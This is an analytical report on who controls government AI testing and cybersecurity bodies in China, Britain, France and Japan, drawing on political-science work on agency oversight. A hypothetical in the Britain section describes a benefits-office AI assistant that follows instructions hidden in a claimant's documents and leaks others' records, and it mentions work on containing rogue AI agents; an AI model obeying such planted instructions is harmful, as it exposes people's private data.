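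The MSS, by contrast, has used second names to hide its ownership of organisations. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreigners know as a think tank, was the ministry's 11th Bureau before a reorganisation in 2018. Joske and Jeon reproduce a 2013 photograph of one of its vice presidents speaking as deputy chief of an unnamed ministry's "research bureau". The Institute of Taiwan Studies, outwardly part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was the ministry's 15th Bureau.

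An outsider may have trouble working out which of the Cyberspace Administration of China's two known superiors made a decision. A cover name hides one of the superiors, so a foreign scholar who talks to a think tank operating under a cover name can't weigh the risk that an intelligence service will read the notes.

### What CNITSEC does

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) looks for weaknesses in software, hardware and networks. Its English self-description, *China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center* (2017), gives 1998 as its founding year. CNITSEC claims to have tested thousands of Chinese and foreign products, trained 100,000 security professionals and completed hundreds of national security reviews. It has designed a way of assessing risks for the party, government departments and large state-owned companies. Its China National Vulnerability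 Database (CNNVD) is a public list of known software flaws.

CNITSEC doesn't name any ministry above it. In English, it claims a mandate from the "central government", while in Chinese it uses the word *zhongyang* ("the centre"), which can also mean the party's central leadership. An outsider who relied on these descriptions would not even know which authority was formally responsible for CNITSEC.

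### The evidence that CNITSEC belongs to the MSS

The best evidence is the career of Wu Shizhong, who was CNITSEC's director from 2005 to 2013 and secretary of its party committee from 2014 to 2018. He also headed the MSS's Science and Technology Bureau in 2009, and probably until 2016, according to Devin Thorne's *BIETA* (2025), published by the American firm Recorded Future. Recorded Future's *China’s Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers* (2017) found that Wu still identified himself as an MSS official in January 2016, when he was deputy head of the national committee for information security standards. His colleagues on that committee presumably knew whom he worked for, so CNITSEC's ownership may be a secret mainly from outsiders.

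Joske and Jeon, writing in a peer-reviewed journal, also conclude that the MSS ran CNITSEC through its Science and Technology Bureau, which was then the 13th Bureau. Since the 2018 reorganisation, the 13th Bureau has been the Counterespionage Bureau, though many accounts still call CNITSEC the "13th Bureau". It isn't publicly known which part of the ministry now handles cybersecurity.

CNITSEC has never officially acknowledged its connection to the MSS. The evidence for it is strong for the years up to 2018 and weaker for the present, though there is no sign that the MSS has given up control of the centre. If the MSS also owns CNITSEC under secret Chinese rules, formal and actual control may be identical, but the public cannot see either.

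### Finding flaws to fix and flaws to use

China's Cybersecurity Law requires a national security review of some technology that operators of critical networks want to buy. In June 2017 CNITSEC's chief engineer, Wang Jun, said the government had certified the centre to carry out these reviews. He said that a government department, an industry or the market, including users and the public, could initiate a review, and that professional third parties would conduct it. According to the Financial Times, cited by Recorded Future, the authorities could ask for a program's source code.

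The MSS also takes part in security reviews under its own name. The review rules revised in 2021 list it among 13 departments that work together under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, with the CAC coordinating them. A foreign company can learn of this role from the rules, but not that one of the supposedly independent testers also belongs to the MSS.

This matters because an intelligence service can use software flaws to break into computers. If a foreign company submits its source code and CNITSEC finds ten flaws, CNITSEC could report only eight for the company to repair. The MSS could then use the other two against the company's customers anywhere in the world, because most products sold in China closely resemble those sold elsewhere. The company could not tell from the report that flaws had been withheld, since it would have received the same report if CNITSEC had found only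 eight.

CNITSEC's vulnerability database creates the same conflict, because an intelligence service that runs such a database can see reports before they become public and can delay entries. In the United States, NIST runs the equivalent database. American intelligence agencies also keep flaws secret for their own use, as the NSA did with the Microsoft flaws that its "Eternal" hacking tools exploited. But the NSA does not run NIST's database, so it cannot delay an entry there.

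In 2017 Recorded Future described this misuse only as a possibility, and cited the same suspicion in a 2009 American diplomatic cable. In 2018 it reported that CNNVD had changed the original publication dates of more than 200 entries after the firm pointed out delays. This is good evidence that somebody wanted to hide the delays, but it doesn't prove that Chinese hackers used each flaw in the meantime, since checking reports can also cause delays.

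### Whether CNITSEC tests AI models

CNITSEC certifies companies that provide AI security services, but no good public source shows that it evaluates AI models itself. Its guide for applicants, *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南（人工智能安全类一级）* (2026), sets the requirements for the lowest of five grades. A company needs at least four full-time registered security professionals and must show ability in 12 areas, including detecting risks in models, protecting data and controlling what a model generates. CNITSEC's assessors read the company's records, interview its staff and watch them use their tools. The certificate costs 36,000 yuan, or about $5,000. If a company objects to the result, CNITSEC's own supervision department investigates.

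CNITSEC has also helped decide how others should test AI. In December 2025 it released a white paper on assessing AI security risks, according to Huanqiu's *永信至诚深度参编《人工智能安全风险测评(2025 年)》白皮书正式发布* (2025). The article is promotional text for a security company that helped write the white paper. The company says more than 60 models are connected to its own testing platform, but the article doesn't mention any model that CNITSEC tested.

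CNITSEC could be testing AI systems for weaknesses even though there is no public evidence of it, because it has the skills and an intelligence service would have little reason to announce such tests. The Chinese bodies that openly test models are elsewhere in government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the subjects of the 2026 tests include coding models, smartphones and AI agents.

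### Tracing a hidden owner: the Beijing institute

Thorne used only public records to try to establish who was behind the Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA), which researches communications and information security.

| Conclusion | Stated confidence | Main records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| BIETA has ties to the MSS | Almost certain | Profiles of four staff; its address beside or inside the apparent MSS headquarters; recruitment material from an MSS university |
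| The MSS leads it | Very likely | Careers of two senior figures, including an MSS science award in 1989 |
| It is a front for the MSS First Research Institute | Likely | A 2003 award to a researcher there with the same name as BIETA's later head; a 2007 patent that shows similar work |

American intelligence agencies use "almost certain" for a probability of 95–99%, "very likely" for 80–95% and "likely" for 55–80%. If Thorne's terms follow that scale, the last conclusion could have up to a 45% chance of being wrong.

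Thorne counted 87 research papers with at least one BIETA author between 1991 and 2023. At least 40 of them dealt with steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary file such as a photograph. Spies can use it to communicate, and hackers can use it to deliver malicious software. But police and universities study it too, so the papers' subject is weak evidence without the personnel records.

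Some of those records depend on matching names. You Xingang ran BIETA from 2008 to 2023, and a man of that name received a youth science award in 2003 as a researcher at the First Research Institute. Thorne checked the ages and found that BIETA's You would have been about 39 in 2003, young enough to qualify for the award. A 2017 award identified a Zhou Linna as an MSS official, but Thorne couldn't confirm that she was the Zhou Linna who had worked at BIETA.

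The pieces of evidence are also less independent than they look. Wu Shizhong and You both held posts at CNITSEC as well as BIETA, so part of the case against BIETA depends on CNITSEC being an MSS organisation. Thorne thanks Alex Joske, co-author of the 2025 study of the ministry's structure, for supporting the research, so agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers.

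Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in finding hostile activity. But Thorne names the records, grades each conclusion separately and states that neither BIETA nor its subsidiary is known to have done anything illegal. The ties to the MSS seem well supported. Orders and budgets would be better evidence of who directs BIETA's daily work, but neither is public.

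### Who steers the AI safety standards

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes many of the country's standards for AI safety. It officially belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, and UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database* lists it there. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a guide to joining national technical committees like TC260, explains that the Standardization Administration approves their creation and that they have no legal personality. Each needs at least 25 members, drawn from producers, users, consumers and others.

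In 2016, the CAC (under its party name), the quality-supervision agency and the Standardization Administration jointly issued a policy document that puts TC260 under the Standardization Administration's "leadership". Under the document, the CAC is responsible for "overall coordination", and other cybersecurity agencies provide support. By Lieberthal's distinction, the Standardization Administration can give orders, while the CAC's role sounds more like guidance.

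The committee's leadership suggests that the CAC has more influence than that wording implies. According to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, Wang Xiujun, a CAC vice minister, chaired the first meeting of TC260's second committee in January 2016. Zhao Zeliang, a later vice chairman, was also the CAC's chief engineer and the head of its cybersecurity bureau (USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*). The agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European standards project in China, shows that another senior CAC official, Wang Jingtao, addressed the committee's plenary session in March 2026. Holding the committee's senior posts gives the CAC a regular say in which standards TC260 works on, whereas a speech is only a courtesy.

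Those standards affect what companies test for. Many public AI services in China have to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. TC260's technical guidance of 2024 tells developers how to do the assessment:

- Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups, the first of which concerns threats to state power and other breaches of "core socialist values". At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
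- Write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
- Write at least 500 that it should answer. It may refuse no more than 5%.

In 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began building its own benchmark for AI models. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, according to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre probably took these from TC260, whose list has the same number of risks and categories. If so, TC260, a committee in which the CAC has great influence, helped decide what another ministry's evaluation body tests without giving it any orders.

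The CAC doesn't fully control TC260. The national standard on generative AI that followed in 2025 was issued under the names of the market regulator and the Standardization Administration. The standard's drafters, as listed in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, include companies, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the CAC's old rival over cybersecurity standards. It isn't entirely clear whether the CAC or the Standardization Administration has the final word, because they appear to settle their differences in private.

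### The CAC's technical centres

The CAC's control over the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, is easier to establish. The party's 2018 reorganisation plan transferred the centre that runs CNCERT from the industry ministry to the CAC's party office. The ministry lost its authority over the centre but still had to support its infrastructure and technical innovation.

In May 2026 CNCERT announced a programme of AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of several agencies, including the CAC, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). "Guidance" is probably accurate for the other agencies, but it understates the CAC's role because the CAC already has the right to direct CNCERT.

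In other arrangements, agencies share control openly. Since April 2026 the CAC and the industry and public security ministries have jointly run a voluntary security-labelling scheme for internet-connected products. Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026) makes all three responsible and assigns label registration to the China Electronics Standardization Institute. The institute belongs to the industry ministry and provides TC260's secretariat. A manufacturer can't tell from the rules which agency would prevail if they disagreed about a product.

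### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit, Chinese experts in Paris presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. In Chinese it is called a research network, which is more accurate because its members are existing institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that its main role was to represent China in international discussions rather than to do domestic testing.

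Chinese law requires most national associations to have a government sponsor, but it is unclear whether this network has registered as an association. Public sources also don't show which department, if any, can give it binding orders. A department may not need that power to influence the network's work. The industry ministry can instruct CAICT, and the education ministry can instruct Tsinghua, so each could act through its own member even if nobody was in charge of the network. A foreign institute that wanted to share test results with the network would need to ask which member would hold them and which ministry could demand a copy.

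## Control from the centre of government and shared supervision: Britain, France and Japan

No other body secretly controls Britain's AI Security Institute, but until July 2026 it had close ties to both the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the prime minister's office, known as No 10. It officially belonged to DSIT, while several of its leaders came from No 10 or worked there at the same time. Then a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. France and Japan also involve several authorities in their institutes, but announced this from the start.

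### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, who headed DSIT. Henry de Zoete, then Sunak's AI adviser, led work to set up the institute that replaced it in November 2023, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

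No 10 therefore did much of the design, while DSIT paid the staff and took formal responsibility. The announcement set no rule for resolving disagreements between the taskforce's two superiors. They hardly needed one at first, because Sunak had created DSIT earlier that year, had chosen its secretary and took a personal interest in AI safety. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes him, rather than any technology secretary, as the institute's creator.

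### Tasks set by the technology secretary

The institute became a directorate, or division, of DSIT and had no legal existence of its own. The technology secretary formally controlled its budget, staff, tasks and publications. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, used this control to rename the institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which DSIT would handle through other programmes.

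Kyle also wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The AI Security Institute has since done the kind of testing he asked for, and by October 2026 its website featured a study comparing the hacking abilities of open and closed models. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

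This is good evidence that the technology secretary could set the institute's tasks, but weaker evidence that he would have won a dispute with its staff, who probably wanted to test the best Chinese models anyway. Kyle's letter doesn't show whether No 10 had asked for the change. But he put the instruction in writing and sent it to Parliament, so it was clear which minister was accountable for the result.

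### Leaders with ties to No 10

The prime minister's office could also influence the institute through its leaders. Ollie Ilott, the institute's director until Adam Beaumont took over, had previously run the prime minister's private office, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. In June 2026 the institute's website listed "Backing from No. 10" among its resources, along with its budget and access to computing power.

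| Person | Post at the institute | Other post |
|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott | Director until Beaumont took over | Earlier ran the prime minister's private office; since August 2026 has led the new AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, an intelligence agency |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | Prime minister's AI adviser until September 2026, then security adviser to the AI Taskforce |
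| Henry de Zoete | Director, named in August 2026 | Prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer, named in August 2026 | Earlier worked on a COVID-19 taskforce run by No 10 and the Cabinet Office |

Leung's two jobs, at the institute and as the prime minister's adviser, mattered more than anyone's former job. If her testers discovered on a Monday that a new model could write working attacks on bank software, she could tell the prime minister that afternoon. The technology secretary might hear on Wednesday, after the institute had written a report and officials had added a covering note. By then the prime minister might have decided what to do. This would have broken no rules, and DSIT would still have been the supervising ministry.

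Beaumont's background is harder to interpret. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took his appointment as a sign that the institute would stay focused on national security and work more closely with the intelligence agencies. His official biography, *Interim Director*, describes him as GCHQ's former chief AI officer. If he had left GCHQ for good, he had less reason to worry about its approval than an official on loan would. The institute confirmed his appointment only after Transformer asked about it, which made it hard for outsiders to find out who had chosen him and why.

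### The end of DSIT

Burnham reorganised the government on 21 July 2026, his first full day as prime minister. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* (2026) reports that DSIT's work on science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department, and most of its digital policy work moved to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. Markson (2026) reports in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the changes took practical effect that day where possible.

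Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10 with the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve him and his ministers. It contains a new AI Taskforce, which has no connection with the 2023 taskforce beyond some of the same people. At least five people have a leading part in this arrangement:

- Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, runs the new office.
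- Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state and minister for the Cabinet Office, provides its political leadership.
- Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the AI Taskforce and attends Cabinet. He also has a post in the business department.
- Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister.
- Ilott, the institute's former director, leads the Taskforce as its senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

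The government's documents differ slightly on where the institute now sits. Its fact sheet on the reorganisation puts the institute in the Cabinet Office, while the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) puts responsibility for it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Both can be true because the two offices overlap. Neither document gives the AI Taskforce authority over the institute or rules it out.

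On 30 November, more than four months after the move, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. An outsider who relied on the website would have named a ministry that no longer existed as the institute's supervisor.

### Whether the move changed who was in control

The evidence suggests that Burnham's reorganisation partly formalised control that No 10 already had over the institute and partly transferred control from DSIT to his own staff.

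Appointments suggest that the organisation chart was catching up with the institute's existing ties to the prime minister. The institute had employed people close to the prime minister since 2023, and de Zoete's appointment as director continued this pattern. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) notes that he had played a key role in founding it. He was not an obvious personal ally of Burnham, the new Labour prime minister, since he had worked for Sunak, a Conservative. His colleague Burnikell had been in charge of safety at the 2023 taskforce, according to Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

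The change in who chooses the institute's tasks was clearer. Kyle had given the institute its instructions as technology secretary, a post that no longer exists. In October Narayan announced that the institute would work on how to contain out-of-control AI agents with the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But Narayan had been a junior minister at DSIT before the reorganisation, so the institute was still dealing with a familiar minister.

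The money now comes through a different department, although the Treasury and Parliament still decide the amount. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost twice its previous annual budget of £66 million, though the effect depends on how long the money has to last. The chancellor, John Healey, announced it in his Budget along with £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments*). The institute may therefore have to share some of its work with the new unit.

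The prime minister receives information from the institute before the public does. In late November its two directors wrote to Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and No 10 published the letter the next day. In December the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could pass its hardest hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. It had expected the test to last for months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Burnham received the results before a Monday statement in which he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control. The public received them on Tuesday.

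There is no sign that Burnham changed or delayed those results, and a prime minister ought to know about them before he speaks. The results also supported what he wanted to say. A better test of who controls publication would be a result that embarrassed him, such as a serious flaw in a system his Taskforce had just bought.

Most likely, No 10 already had a strong influence on who led the institute and could learn its results early, while DSIT set its tasks and paid for it. The 2026 move put all these powers in one place. There is no publicly known case from before July 2026 in which DSIT and No 10 gave the institute conflicting instructions, so outsiders cannot say whose would have prevailed. It is also unclear who must now approve the institute's reports. Future disagreements may be even harder to see, because the supervising department exists to serve the prime minister.

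### Access and speed

Supporters of the move can argue that an institute near the prime minister gets attention quickly and can ask for his help. It needs this help because it cannot legally force companies to hand over their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute had said that nobody outside the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

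For those 17 days, a foreign government apparently had more control than any British minister over what the institute could test. When Narayan announced in October that testing of the latest models was under way, he credited conversations with the Americans, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A prime minister is better placed than a science minister to have such conversations, but Burnham could have had them just as easily if the institute had stayed in DSIT.

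The institute also worked quickly before it left DSIT. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to the first Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The case for the Cabinet Office is stronger if the problem is getting other departments to act on the institute's results. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* defends the department but concedes that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government.

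### Promoting AI and testing it

The AI Taskforce's main job is to spread AI through public services and the economy. Suppose it plans to give every benefits office an AI assistant by April. In February the institute discovers that the assistant will follow instructions hidden in a claimant's documents, so a criminal could use a false application to extract other people's records. Fixing this would take three months. Narayan would have to choose between meeting a deadline he is responsible for and acting on a warning from testers in the same office.

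DSIT had this conflict too, because it promoted AI while supervising the institute. Kyle's letter praised the technology's "extraordinary potential" in the same paragraph as its dangers. But the prime minister has now personally endorsed the promotion of AI. A science secretary who wanted to suppress a bad result might have been deterred by the risk that No 10 would hear about it from Leung, but it is less clear who would deter the Cabinet Office.

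The government says it modelled the new Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which had a clear line to the prime minister. That comparison supports keeping promotion and testing apart, because the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded without combining buying and testing. It belonged to the business department and bought vaccines, while a medicines regulator under the health department decided whether they were safe.

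Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to lead the introduction of AI into public services, because this would overstretch its technical staff. They would prefer it to help British AI-testing companies win government work, for example by setting the standards those companies must meet. They acknowledge that this would go beyond its present role as a research body and require a political decision. The people who would now make that decision also want British AI companies to grow.

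### What the reorganisation cost

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimates that creating a department costs at least £15 million upfront, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Lost productivity costs much more. Dunlop, who works at the think tank, says a reorganisation could cost hundreds of millions of pounds in total, because officials need new computer systems, have to align different pay scales and spend months working out who does what. She also points out that Narayan's responsibilities are split between two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service, the unit that builds online services for the public.

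Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Such departures would hurt the institute more than most offices, since it has only a little over 100 technical staff, and they can earn more in industry. Leung gave up her full-time posts two months later, but the government attributed this to personal circumstances, so it doesn't prove Hogarth right. Hogarth's public criticism of the prime minister's decision suggests that people at the institute had some freedom in practice, even though it has no legal independence.

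### France: two offices in charge

Two offices with different purposes jointly steer France's institute, INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security works for the prime minister, while the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises helps French businesses grow. The government said in January 2025 that INESIA would not be a new legal entity.

INESIA instead brings together four existing bodies. The national cybersecurity agency is part of the defence secretariat. The national metrology laboratory, which tests products and measuring instruments, answers to the industry minister. Inria, a computer science institute, answers to both the research and industry ministers. PEReN, a small group of data experts who help regulators, works for several ministers but depends on the enterprise directorate for its administration and funding.

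The announcement had no rule for breaking a tie. Under the French constitution, the prime minister directs the government's work, so a dispute that officials and ministers couldn't settle would go to him. This gives the defence secretariat an advantage because it reports to him. It isn't certain to win, since prime ministers care about French companies as well as national security.

Because INESIA isn't a legal entity, it can't hold money or employ people. Its four members provide the staff, and whoever funds a member can influence how much time it spends on INESIA's work. The announcement didn't name anyone who must approve INESIA's reports. But the defence secretariat is responsible for the rules that protect defence secrets, and if it decided that a result was too dangerous to publish, the enterprise directorate would have trouble objecting.

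Each leader has access to its own experts, through the cybersecurity agency and PEReN, so either could notice if the other misrepresented a result. This only helps if they want different things. If the testers found that a leading French company's model gave useful advice on making nerve gas, the defence secretariat might want to keep the finding secret so that nobody would try the advice, and the enterprise directorate might want the same to protect the company. Sharing control between them would then do nothing to inform the public.

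### Japan: one host and many advisers

Japan's AI Safety Institute has a single host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). When the government opened the institute, it named ten ministries and agencies that would take part, including the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat, the police and the ministries for defence, foreign affairs, communications and education. Officials from these bodies meet to discuss the institute's work.

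They don't all have the same power. Because IPA belongs to the economy ministry, Japan's general law on public agencies lets the economy minister appoint its head, set its goals for several years at a time and approve its plan for meeting them. The ministry also provides most of IPA's public funding. If the police wanted the institute to spend six months testing whether models help fraudsters, and this didn't fit the economy minister's goals, they could make their case at a meeting, but the minister would have far more ways to get the institute to do something else.

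If two ministers disagree about which of them has the legal authority to decide something, Japan's Cabinet Act lets the prime minister settle the question after taking it to the cabinet. Ministries normally try to settle ordinary disagreements about the institute's work among themselves. Since September 2025 they have also been able to take AI policy questions to a headquarters that the prime minister chairs and all the ministers belong to.

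The institute publishes under its own name. Its best-known early publications were two guides from September 2024, one on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and the other on red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ministries rarely object to guides like these. It would be clearer who controls publication if the institute wanted to release a damaging assessment of a Japanese company's model and one of the ten objected.

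| | Britain since July 2026 | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official supervision | Cabinet Office | Defence secretariat and enterprise directorate | Economy ministry, through IPA |
| Who breaks a tie | Prime minister | Prime minister | Economy minister on IPA's goals; prime minister and cabinet on disputed powers |
| Who pays | Cabinet Office | The four member bodies | Mainly the economy ministry |
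| Who publishes | The institute; final approval unclear | No approving office named at launch | The institute, with IPA as its host |

### Shared control on paper and in practice

In France, a security office and a business office both direct the testing institute, and this arrangement is public. A company considering sharing an unreleased model can therefore ask each office what it will do with the results. In Britain, Leung was both the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's adviser until she stepped back in September 2026. Both posts were public, but no published rule governed which results she could take from one job to the other.

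Written arrangements also last longer than those that depend on one person. The French defence secretariat will remain one of INESIA's leaders even if the secretariat's head resigns. In Britain, Leung herself was the link between the institute and No 10. When she stepped back, the government said only that it would appoint another AI adviser in due course, and the next adviser may have no post at the institute. Sean Cairncross's departure from the White House similarly raised doubt about whether his reported role in managing the American centre would continue.

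In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) borrows a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can see what a body does, someone can make it explain itself, and someone can impose consequences. A written list of supervisors helps mostly with the second, because Parliament or a journalist can use it to find out whom to ask, though it doesn't guarantee an answer. France and Japan have named the authorities involved, but their founding announcements left out much of what would matter in a dispute, including who could stop a report.

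Formally sharing control can also slow a body down. If both French offices must agree before a report comes out, either can block it, and France would find it hard to match Britain's six-day turnaround on Mythos. Under an informal arrangement, one well-placed person can get a decision in an afternoon. Britain could keep much of that speed by publishing a short document stating who may give the institute instructions and how long its minister or the prime minister may delay a report. The document would also state that both receive results at the same time.

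## How to tell who controls a body

Suppose an AI testing institute published 40 reports last year and its supervising ministry liked all of them. The institute may be obeying the ministry. Its staff may simply want what the ministry wants, and would have written the same reports without supervision. Or the institute may be obeying the prime minister's office, which happened to agree with the ministry all 40 times. Another 40 such reports wouldn't help an outsider tell which explanation is right, because all three fit them equally well.

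Social scientists call explanations like these observationally equivalent. In the 1980s, American political scientists argued over a well-known example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

### The dispute over the Federal Trade Commission

During the 1970s the FTC sued the country's largest oil producers and cereal makers, investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people in Washington thought the commission was out of control, and senators criticised it at hearings that September. Over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising rule and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself a veto over the commission's rules.

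The usual explanation was that Congress hadn't been paying attention. It rarely held hearings on regulators and approved their budgets and appointees with little discussion, and its members often knew little about their work. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) challenged this view. Their magazine article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, explained that Congress would appear just as inattentive if it had firm control. An agency that knows what its overseers will punish avoids doing it, so the overseers seldom need to hold hearings.

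Since the lack of hearings fit both theories, Weingast and Moran asked whether the commission's work changed when its overseers' wishes changed. They measured those wishes by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gave members of the Senate subcommittee responsible for the FTC. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. They compared the ratings from 1964 to 1976 with the kinds of cases the commission brought in those years. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of the cases came under the new Truth-in-Lending Act, and a smaller share came under older laws on fur and wool labels and on price discrimination.

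They explained the 1979 clash the same way. After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In their account, the commission was still pursuing cases that the previous members had encouraged, and the new members punished it for them. As late as 1977, Congress was complaining that the commission wrote its rules too slowly.

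Terry Moe objected in 1987 that this overstated Congress's influence. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his article, he pointed out that an agency has to satisfy the White House, the president's budget office, the whole chamber and its own factions as well as one subcommittee. President Nixon had appointed two successive FTC chairmen who dismissed staff hired as political favours and turned the commission into an active defender of consumers. Many members of Congress resisted because they valued those jobs as rewards for supporters. If Moe was right, the subcommittee may have liked what the commission was doing without causing it.

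Moe also doubted that Congress's means of control were as strong as they looked. The president chooses the appointees, new laws are hard to pass, and cutting the budget of an agency that enforces too little leaves it able to enforce even less. A ministry would have the same problem if it cut the budget of a testing institute that ran too few tests. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, from the same collection of notes, records that the original statistical analysis also had serious problems and that the two men redid it with a colleague in 1986.

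Weingast and Moran were right that an absence of visible supervision doesn't prove independence. But Moe's objection matters more to anyone who suspects that an AI testing body answers to a second overseer. A body can follow one overseer's wishes closely for years because another overseer, who wants the same things, is giving the orders. An outsider can tell which one controls the body only by finding occasions when the two wanted different things.

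### What counts as a disagreement

An outsider can learn more about who controls an institute when the possible controllers disagree than when they agree. Suppose the outsider thinks a ministry and a prime minister's office are equally likely to be in control. Suppose also that if both want a report published, the institute will publish it 95% of the time, whichever is in charge. Publication then leaves the odds at 50:50.

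Now suppose that the ministry wants the next report published, the prime minister's office wants it withheld, and no report appears. The report would be missing 90% of the time if the prime minister's office is in charge, and 20% of the time if the ministry is, because reports are sometimes late for ordinary reasons. A missing report is therefore 4.5 times as likely if the prime minister's office is in charge, so the outsider should now put the chance of that at about 82%. A second, unrelated case of the same kind would raise it to 95%.

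Many apparent disagreements are worth much less than this. A good one meets four conditions:

- Each side's wishes were on record before the decision. Afterwards, a minister who lost has a reason to claim to have agreed all along.
- The institute could have gone either way. If the developer had withdrawn its model, there would have been no report whoever was in charge.
- Both sides cared about the outcome. A prime minister's office that lets the ministry choose a report's title hasn't given up anything it values.
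- The losing side didn't change its mind on the merits.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because the signed decision looks the same whether the minister was persuaded or gave in. The minister's later decisions can help, since a minister who was persuaded will probably make the same choice unprompted when a similar case comes up.

The disputes that become public are also a biased sample. A ministry usually keeps quiet when it expects to lose and picks fights it expects to win, so counting its victories exaggerates its control. Disputes that neither side planned are more informative. For example, if a tester discovers a dangerous ability the week before a summit, both sides have to react before either has worked out who would win.

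An outsider can sometimes tell who controls a body without seeing an open dispute. If the prime minister's office changes its view in March, the ministry doesn't, and the institute's programme changes in April, the institute was probably following the prime minister's office. Weingast and Moran used this method when they compared the FTC's cases with the changing views of senators. The method fails if something else, such as a major cyberattack in February, led both the prime minister's office and the institute to change their views.

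### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers who study hundreds of agencies can't investigate every dispute, so they score each agency's legal protections and compare the scores with signs of political pressure, such as how often an agency's head is replaced.

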